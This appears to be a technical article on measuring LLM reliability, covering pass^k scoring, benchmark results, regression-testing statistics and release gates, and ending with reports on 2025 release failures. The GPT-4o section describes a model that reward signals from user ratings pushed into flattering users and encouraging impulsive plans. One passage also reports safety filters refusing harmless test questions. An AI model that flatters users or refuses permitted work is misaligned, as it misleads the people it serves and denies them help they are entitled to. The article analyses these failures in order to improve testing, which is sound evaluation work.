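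Faulty questions can badly distort the results of a test on which models should score almost perfectly. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen older benchmarks by hand. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic stories, about three quarters of the models' apparent errors came from bad questions or wrong answer keys. Even after the clean-up, almost every model failed some easy questions on almost every benchmark.

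In Humanity's First Exam, wrong reference answers to five prompts could lower the best possible score by nearly 4 points, because each could spoil a different family. The audit rejected almost half of the families it examined, so it probably also missed a few faults.

Google has published 28 of the families and keeps the other 108 private, so that developers can't train models on them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a public contest to find new easy questions that models still get wrong runs until 15 December 2026.

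### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k are correct. Programmers use pass@k when a model can write several programs and tests can pick out one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the airline tasks in the Princeton study, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake.

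If a model passes c of n runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and set k to 4.

Suppose the online shop's support assistant reads the total on a photographed receipt correctly in five of six runs. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. All 15 ways to choose four of the six runs include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%.

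A simpler estimate of pass^4 raises the pass rate to the fourth power, which gives 48% here. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing office work, gives both methods. The simpler one is too high on average when there are few runs. If a prompt's true pass probability is 50%, the chance of four successes in a row is 6.25%. With six runs, the formula above averages 6.25%, but the simpler estimate averages 13%.

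Kelly and colleagues score a whole family by multiplying the pass^4 values of its four prompts. If the assistant reads three other receipts correctly in every run, the family's score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%. This score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that all 16 tries, four on each prompt, succeed. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds.

Unlike outcome consistency in the Princeton study, pass^k gives no credit for failing every time.

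### Results for 18 models

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. These are the results for eight of the 18 models, each at the highest level of reasoning tested:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
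| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The margins of error on family pass^4 are between 4 and 8 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

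Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for every model. This measure is too lenient to support Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that when leading models fail easy tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability. A model would score 100% even if it always solved one prompt in each family and never solved the other three.

The results for single prompts are more informative. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts with mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra was highly consistent, with only 0.4 points between its pass@4 and pass^4. Almost all of its shortfall came from about 11 prompts that it failed nearly every time, so running it again would rarely help. The gap was 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and much weaker model, so running that model again would often help.

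Because one failure can spoil a family, the score also depends on how the failures are spread. An invented model that gets 97.8% of all tries right could have any of these scores:

| Where the failures fall | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2.2% of the time | 70% |
| 12 prompts always fail, each in a different family | 91% |
| 12 prompts always fail and fill three families | 98% |

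GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same average, is close to the second row.

### What the models got wrong

An LLM judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, usually off by one. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, often led to errors.

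Nobody checked these labels systematically by hand, but a second judge from Google assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The 73% figure is less disproportionate than it seems, because 58% of the prompts contain an image.

Some mistakes were unrelated to visual perception. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail in a puzzle and solved the familiar version, or accepted a false premise. Small models sometimes reached the right result step by step but then gave a different answer.

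Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Such hedging could help a user decide which answers to check, but only if the models hedge less when they are right. The researchers didn't label the correct answers for hedging, so it is unknown whether they do.

### The uneven effect of extra reasoning

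Many models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. Kelly and colleagues compared low effort with the highest effort for each model. More reasoning mostly raised family pass^4, since family pass@4 was already close to 100%. The effect varied widely between models and between kinds of question (each cell shows family pass^4 at low, then highest effort):

| Model | All questions | Mathematics and rules | Vision |
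|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74% → 92% | 57% → 98% | 84% → 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63% → 81% | 55% → 98% | 67% → 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% → 68% | 44% → 85% | 36% → 56% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 87% → 86% | 96% → 98% | 82% → 77% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 70% → 69% | 86% → 93% | 62% → 48% |

Gemini 4 Neon used about twelve times as much reasoning at the highest setting and gained nothing overall. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse on vision, but the margin of error is about 13 points because there are only 51 vision families. Across the 18 models, extra reasoning added 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects.

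A likely explanation is that a model can check a calculation by going through it again, but writing more text doesn't help it much if it has misread the picture. Other results fit this only in part. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that using more computation on each answer helped with visual reasoning but could hurt on tasks that only require looking. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), reasoning changed the average score of twelve open models by only 0.9 points, but it raised scores by 13.9 points on counting colours and lowered them by 8.9 on judging volume. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, reasoning helped every model at every level.

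A team should therefore measure how more reasoning affects its own tasks before paying for it. The shop might find that the extra reasoning makes refund calculations more dependable but doesn't help with receipts.

### A boundary with small gaps

Models rarely failed most of the prompts in a family, as they would if they lacked the skill altogether. For each of the 12 best models, in between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs.

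When Gemini 4 Carbon failed one prompt in a family, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Its average pass^4 on a single prompt was 93.8%. Its family score would be 77.4% (0.938⁴) if prompts failed independently, and 93.8% if all the prompts in a family always passed or failed together. The actual score was 80.5%, much closer to the score for independent failures.

This is a problem for methods that report one pass rate per skill, such as EvalTree. A model can have a high pass rate on counting objects and still miscount one picture every time. A test with one prompt per skill would probably miss that picture, and a fix for one failed prompt might be weak evidence about the next.

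Different models tend to fail the same prompt within a family. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average. The figure would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 failures combined.

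Something in these prompts must be hard for models in general, perhaps an awkward overlap in the picture. The prompts may also be harder for people. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the seeds, so they can't rule this out for any particular variant. They report that seeds and variants were about equally hard for models on average, but a few variants could still be unusually hard.

### Difficulty for people and for models

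Where human results were available, people and models found different things hard. People were least accurate on mathematics and rules (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while models scored 98% on mathematics and rules and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the skills people found easier. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

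The comparison has some weaknesses. The human figures come from all 315 candidate seeds, while the model figures come from the 136 that survived. People also worked without calculators, and many of their errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. The five models the researchers used while writing the questions showed the same order of categories on all 315 seeds, so the difference in questions probably isn't the main cause.

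The negative correlation in Humanity's First Exam is unusual and may be partly due to its choice of questions, so it may not hold for others. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested models on six kinds of task designed for children, and the kinds that were harder for children were generally harder for models too. Within individual kinds of task, the correlations were mostly positive but small. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no relationship on most of its datasets.

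Models aren't good at judging human difficulty either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate how hard exam questions were for students, and their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. A team that asks a model to pick out "easy" test questions could therefore get a poor selection, whether it wants questions that are easy for people or for models.

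### How much the design affects the scores

As with ProbeLLM's search, the scores don't estimate how often a model gets everyday questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that earlier models had failed.

The selection also exaggerates progress. GPT-5.5 had a family pass^4 of 51.7%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-5.5 was one of the models whose failures decided which questions to keep, so the test includes some questions that it failed by bad luck. The comparison among newer models is fairer, because the researchers released none of the questions before choosing them and 16 of the 18 models came out after prompt collection ended.

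The results also don't show that models are less reliable than people. People were right 90.8% of the time on the final seeds, even after the researchers had removed the seeds that people did badly on. The 12 best models had a single-try accuracy above 90.8% across all the prompts. Nobody asked the same person to answer four versions of a question four times each, so there is no human figure for family pass^4.

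Refusals count as failures, which affects only the Claude models. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers. Because a single refusal can make a whole family fail, these refusals lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Treating a refusal as a failure is reasonable for harmless questions, but a team should count refusals and wrong answers separately, because a wrong answer usually does more harm.

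The choice has little effect on the ranking. When the researchers counted every refusal, cut-off answer and software error as correct, only three pairs of neighbouring models changed places.

### When every answer has to be right

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent. For example, pass@k suits a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses pass^k for agents that update business records, where a run succeeds only if the agent makes every required change and no incorrect ones.

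Customer service, the original use for pass^k, is a less clear case. If 10,000 customers each send the shop one receipt and the assistant misreads 2.2% of them, it will make about 220 mistakes. That number depends only on the average pass rate, however the failures are spread. pass^k becomes useful if the shop wants to know whether a customer who sends the same receipt twice will get the correct refund both times.

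The strict measure fits best when one mistake spoils the whole job and nobody checks the parts. Suppose the assistant adds up 16 receipts for an expense claim. If it has a 97.8% chance of reading each one correctly, and the errors are independent, only 70% of the claims will be right. To get 95% of claims right, it would need a 99.7% chance of reading each receipt correctly.

Six runs per prompt can't establish a rate that high. A prompt that passes 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six. To be 95% confident that the assistant reads at least 99.7% of receipts correctly, the shop would need to test it on about 1,000 different receipts, drawn at random from those its customers send, and find no errors.

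## Testing a new version against the old one

An agent's score can vary by several points between runs of the same version. In one set-up, Bjarnason and colleagues ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B ten times on 500 software repair tasks. It solved 21.4% of them in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. If the worst run had come from an old version and the best from a new one, the developers could easily have announced a five-point gain.

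Tiny differences early in a run can change the outcome. On one task, two runs of this model at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then phrased the next step differently. One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

Scores on short questions also vary between runs of the same model. In *LLM regression testing*, a field test by the company Verne, Arnob (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer 150 school mathematics problems ten times. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. A rule that counts any gap of 3 points as a change would have raised a false alarm in 10 of the 45 possible comparisons between runs.

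*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise is the variation between runs on the same questions, and a team can reduce it by running each question more times. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. More runs don't reduce it, but giving both versions the same questions and comparing their results question by question can remove much of it.

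### Comparing the versions task by task

Suppose the online shop's old assistant passes 440 of 500 tasks and the new one passes 424, so the score drops from 88% to 84.8%. If each version had taken a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points and the p-value about 0.14. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about one time in seven, so the drop would be inconclusive.

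But both versions took the same tasks, and the results can be matched:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 410 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 46 |

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 44 tasks whose result changed. If the versions are equally good, a changed task is as likely to be a new failure as a new pass, so there should be about 22 of each. With b new failures and c new passes, the test computes

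(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 14)² / 44 ≈ 5.8,

which gives a p-value of about 0.016. The drop is now fairly strong evidence of a regression. The other 456 tasks were equally easy or hard for both versions, and leaving them out lowers the standard error to 1.3 points.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend an exact version of the test that looks only for losses. It gives the chance of at least 30 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.011. On roughly 20,000 questions, this test detected a loss of 0.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B after the researchers reduced the numerical precision of some of its calculations.

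They also ran a smaller Llama model in four set-ups that should not affect accuracy, such as on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed, but the test correctly found no loss of accuracy. Counting changed results is therefore a poor way to detect a regression. Compressing the small model one way changed 8.7% of its results without making it less accurate, while compressing it another way changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

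McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent. If 20 of the 30 new failures are variations of one discount-code refund, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and the p-value is too low. The test also doesn't identify which of the 30 failures are real.

### Which new failures are real

If a prompt has pass probability p and nothing changes, the chance that it passes in one run and fails in the next is p(1 − p). Rerunning 100 prompts with a pass probability of 0.5 therefore produces about 25 new failures and about 25 new passes. With a pass probability of 0.95, it produces only about 5 of each. Boundary samples are the most sensitive to real changes but cause the most false alarms.

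A stable average score can hide changes in individual test results between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

Ten runs per version are too few to judge a single boundary sample. If the true pass rate is 50% on both versions, two sets of ten runs will still differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 50% to 30%, a team would need about 90 runs per version.

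In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how misleading single runs are. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably regressed if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for testing many questions.

They then drew one run per question from each model and compared those. The comparisons showed 175 new failures in total, of which only 87 were reliable regressions. In 8 of the others, the newer model had reliably improved but happened to fail on the run drawn. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

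More runs are not always the best use of a budget. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. The variance of an average score over N problems with R runs each is

(B + W/R) / N,

where B is the variance in pass probability between problems and W is the average of p(1 − p). Repetition shrinks only W/R. The models passed or failed about 80% of the problems in all five runs, so W was small. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. The researchers recommend a pilot with two or three runs, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

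That advice is for estimating how a model will do on new problems. A regression suite also has to show whether particular tasks still work. For that purpose, B does not contribute to the error, and extra runs reduce all of the remaining error. The shop could run every task three times, then run those with mixed results many more times on both versions.

The team should average the runs of each task before comparing versions. Treating five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The team can then use a paired t-test to check whether the mean difference per task is further from zero than chance would explain.

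This test raised no false alarms in Arnob's 45 comparisons. But with one run of 150 problems, the smallest change it could reliably detect was about 8 points, so it could have missed a serious regression. Arnob estimates that 500 problems with ten runs each would lower that threshold to 1.4 points.

### Why failed tasks look better on retest

The shop's assistant fails 45 of 900 routine requests. The team rewrites the assistant's instructions and reruns those 45 requests, and 43 of them pass. This may not show that the rewrite helped. If every routine request has a 95% chance of passing, the 45 requests failed by chance the first time, and about 43 would have passed on a rerun with the old instructions. Statisticians call this effect regression towards the mean.

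If a team fills its regression suite with tasks that the old version passed once, a model can appear to get worse even if it hasn't changed. Out of 100 boundary tasks, which the model passes about half the time, about 50 pass and enter the suite. About 25 of those then fail on the next run.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 exam questions, with ten runs each. Average accuracy rose by just 1.6 points. Among questions that the old version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved by more than the paper's threshold for noise and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved.

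Part of this pattern comes from the method. Cacioli left out questions that both versions always got right, so a question the old version always got right is included only if the new version did worse on it. The threshold of about 17 points, used for every question, is also too low for boundary samples, because a question whose pass probability stayed at 0.5 would exceed it about half the time.

To avoid this bias, a team should choose tasks with one set of runs and measure them with another. It should also rerun the old version alongside the new one. If the old instructions pass 41 of the 45 requests on a fresh run and the new ones pass 43, the rewrite made little difference.

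### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found such flips across text classification tasks, even after very slight changes in how the new model was trained.

Frontier models have them too. These are Xu and Wu's results for two successive updates. SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH olympiad mathematics, and IFBench following precise instructions:

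| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably improved | Questions reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

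Every update made the model worse on some questions and better on others, whether its average score rose or fell. When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between versions, their procedure found almost no reliable changes, so noise can't explain these figures. However, they chose tests on which the models had mixed results, so an easier workload would probably show fewer changes.

GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on IFBench was mostly due to formatting. Its drop of 3.9 points shrank to 0.04 under more lenient scoring that ignores surface formatting. A shop whose software reads the assistant's answers automatically should use the strict score, because an answer in the wrong format could stop a refund. If a person reads the answers, the lenient score is probably more relevant.

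Rates can be much higher when a study uses single runs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared small open models on one answer per question. Going from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 missed 29% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On GSM8K, which was easy for both models, the figure was 2.6%.

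The 29% is a share of the old model's correct answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* defines the rate as a share of all questions, which makes it 12%. Some of the 29% is retest bias, since the old model got only about 41% of the questions right and must have guessed some of those.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* used distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one, and ensembles, which combine several models' predictions. *MUSCLE* (2024) added a small trained component, called an adapter, to the new model to keep its answers compatible with the old model's. On one multiple-choice test, the adapter lowered the share of negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but the share rose from 3.1% to 3.3% when it was used in an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2.

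A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't retrain it this way, but it could keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases, choosing them by how much the two models' predictions differed. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on a small programming test, where the method repaired only 5 of 17 flips. It stayed the same in another case and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The method also needs access to the models' internal probabilities.

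### Building a release gate

The shop should write down its conditions before it sees any results from the new version. It should also try the gate on two sets of runs of the old version. A gate that often blocks an unchanged version needs more tests or looser limits.

The first condition is that the overall score drops by no more than a set amount, say 2 points. The gate should require the whole 95% confidence interval for the change to lie above a 2-point loss. Finding no significant drop isn't enough, because a small test rarely detects one. If 3 of 50 tasks newly fail and 1 newly passes, the p-value is 0.63, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 4.

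In the 500-task example, the interval runs from a loss of 5.8 points to a loss of 0.6. The new version is probably worse, and the shop can't be confident that the loss is acceptable, so the version fails this condition. If 8.8% of results change, as they did here, the suite would need about 1,700 tasks to give even an equally good version an 80% chance of passing.

Small losses can also add up. Ten releases that each lose 1 point could all meet the limit but together leave the assistant 10 points worse. The shop should therefore compare each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the one in use.

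Xu and Wu point out that a release check based only on the average would have accepted six of their comparisons, even though between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions reliably regressed in each. Each important failure cluster therefore needs its own minimum pass rate. For currency refunds, where the old version passes 45 of 100, a minimum of 40% would block a new version that passes only 25, even if better results on routine requests kept the average from falling.

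A floor close to the current pass rate causes false alarms. If each refund has a 45% chance of passing, an unchanged assistant falls below a 40% floor in about 13% of single runs. Running each refund five times reduces this to about 1%.

Testing more clusters also produces more false alarms, as it does when EvalTree tests many groups. With ten independent clusters and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the gate would block 40% of harmless versions. Kübler and colleagues offer a test for this. It finds the group with the largest drop relative to its noise, then simulates coin tosses to estimate how often chance alone would produce a drop that extreme in at least one group.

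A single confirmed case of a severe error, such as sending a refund to another customer's account, should block a release however good the average is. Finding none is weaker evidence, since the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 independent attempts with no cases. The shop should concentrate these tests on requests where such an error could happen, and have its payment software refuse any transfer to the wrong account.

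The same stated confidence may correspond to a different error rate in the new version, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a shop's assistant answers customers directly when it states at least 90% confidence and passes other requests to staff. In a test of 1,000 requests, both versions get 880 right and state at least 90% confidence on 600. The old version gets 570 of those 600 right and the new one gets 540, so the number of wrong answers that reach customers doubles from 30 to 60. The shop would have to raise the threshold before release and check the new threshold on fresh requests.

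People should review results that fall close to a limit and new failures that may be grading errors. They should see both versions' answers without knowing which is which. If the team reruns tasks to settle a doubtful result, it should rerun all 44 changed tasks on both versions, because rerunning only the 30 new failures on the new version would make that version look better than it is.

Reviewers' time is limited, so a team may want to combine a few human judgments with many automatic ones. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical method that uses the human judgments to correct the automatic scores. They applied it to a commercial question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month, comparing candidate models on correctness, refusals and style.

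### Keeping the suite useful

Tests become less useful as models improve. For example, Vendrow and colleagues report that the best accuracy on MATH rose from 6.2% in 2021 to 94.8%, and on GSM8K from about 34% to 96.8%. Xu and Wu found only 2 of 30 MMLU-Pro questions and 8 of 30 GPQA Diamond questions on which at least one of their three models had mixed results.

The shop shouldn't delete a test just because every version has passed it, since it can still catch a new fault. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never varied. Removing those would cut the suite by almost half and keep 86% to 89% of the results that changed in two compressed versions of the model.

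Removing questions to save money works well for a test of average accuracy, but it is risky for a regression suite. The removed questions include those the old model always got right, where a new failure is most likely to be real and users least expect it. Running those questions less often would be a safer way to save money.

Leakage, where test questions end up in the new version's training data, is harder to notice. It can raise the new version's score even if the model hasn't improved, and a paired test will favour the new version because the old one was not trained on those questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by using the 100 newest problems from a programming website. The shop can keep part of its suite private and regularly write new tasks of the same kinds. If the new version beats the old one only on the existing tasks, leakage is a likely explanation.

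A change of judge can look like a change in the assistant. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) warns that marking can suddenly become stricter or more lenient when a service replaces the model a team uses as its judge, though it gives no measurements. The shop should save every answer with its mark, so that a new judge can re-mark both versions' answers. It should also check the new judge against a set of answers that people have marked.

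When a customer reports a new failure, the team first reproduces it several times and agrees on the correct answer. It then adds the request and a few variations to the test suite, but hides some of the variations from the people working on the fix. If the fix works only on the variations they saw, it is too narrow. The team must also run the old version on the new tasks, since its earlier score came from a suite without them.

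### When the old model disappears

A release gate normally lets a company keep the old version if the new one fails, but companies that rent a model don't always have that choice. GitHub (2026) announced on 3 September that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop four models on 2 October. One was Claude Opus 4.7, and GitHub suggested Claude Opus 5 as an alternative. According to AI in Testing Daily, business customers also lost Claude Opus 5 in mid-November.

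Some models get longer notice, such as the six months OpenAI gave for one of its image models. According to an OpenAI schedule quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*, the original August 2025 GPT-5 stops working on 11 December 2026, and the recommended replacement is GPT-5.5.

*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that about 80% of real switches to a replacement model came only after the old one was no longer available. The share was higher when the provider had given less notice. The resulting failures were often quiet, so a developer might not notice them right away.

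The most urgent job after a retirement notice is to run the whole suite on the old model, several times per task, and save the answers. Once the model is gone, nobody can rerun it to check whether a failure is new or send risky requests back to it, an approach Sheng and Lu tried.

The shop can then test several replacements this way, including models the provider didn't recommend. The best score is probably partly luck, so the shop should measure that model again on fresh tasks. If none meets every condition, the shop can still limit the damage, for example by choosing the model that handles routine requests best and sending currency refunds to its staff until the assistant handles them well enough.

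## GPT-4o and Claude in 2025: faults that passed release testing

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of faults that their release tests had missed. OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered its users. Anthropic had introduced errors into the systems that run its Claude models, without changing the models themselves.

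### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It praised people too readily and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions placed ahead of every conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

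The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One affected reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

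Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use stored prompts instead of live users, on mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. These users seemed to like the new version.

Only the expert testers, experienced staff who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, had doubts. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

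No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, but that work was not yet part of release testing. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, rather than with risks to ordinary users, such as someone who asks ChatGPT whether to act on an angry impulse.

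OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers were uneasy. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The pipeline's most obvious omission was a test for sycophancy. A simple test would ask each question with and without the user's opinion and count how often the answer moves towards that opinion. It would also have to cover more than facts. The sycophancy scale in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation measures whether a model gives in to false claims, and a model could score well on it and still encourage a user's anger.

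A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge the result, so a model that wins approval by flattery would do well at both stages. Similarly, if the online shop's support assistant starts granting refunds that the policy forbids, customers will probably rate it more highly, and a larger trial would only make the shop more certain that customers prefer it. The shop could find the problem by checking the refunds against its policy.

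The testers' unease was harder to act on because it didn't identify a fault. A company can't block every release that feels slightly off, but it can investigate before deciding. The testers could have saved the conversations that bothered them for a blind comparison of the two versions.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. For some releases, it planned to have volunteers try the model first. It promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

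A milder fault a few months later also came from a reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. The mentions then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting.

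No test score fell. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. An average over all responses hides most of an effect this concentrated, so a team would have to compare results by personality setting to see it.

A sycophancy test couldn't have found the habit of mentioning goblins either, but this time OpenAI acted on its staff's impressions. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI now gives testers' impressions more weight, because mentions of goblins are much easier to identify than a slightly wrong tone.

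### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three overlapping faults. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers it through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
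|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| Most probable word dropped | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

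About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many people. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a series of worse answers while others noticed nothing.

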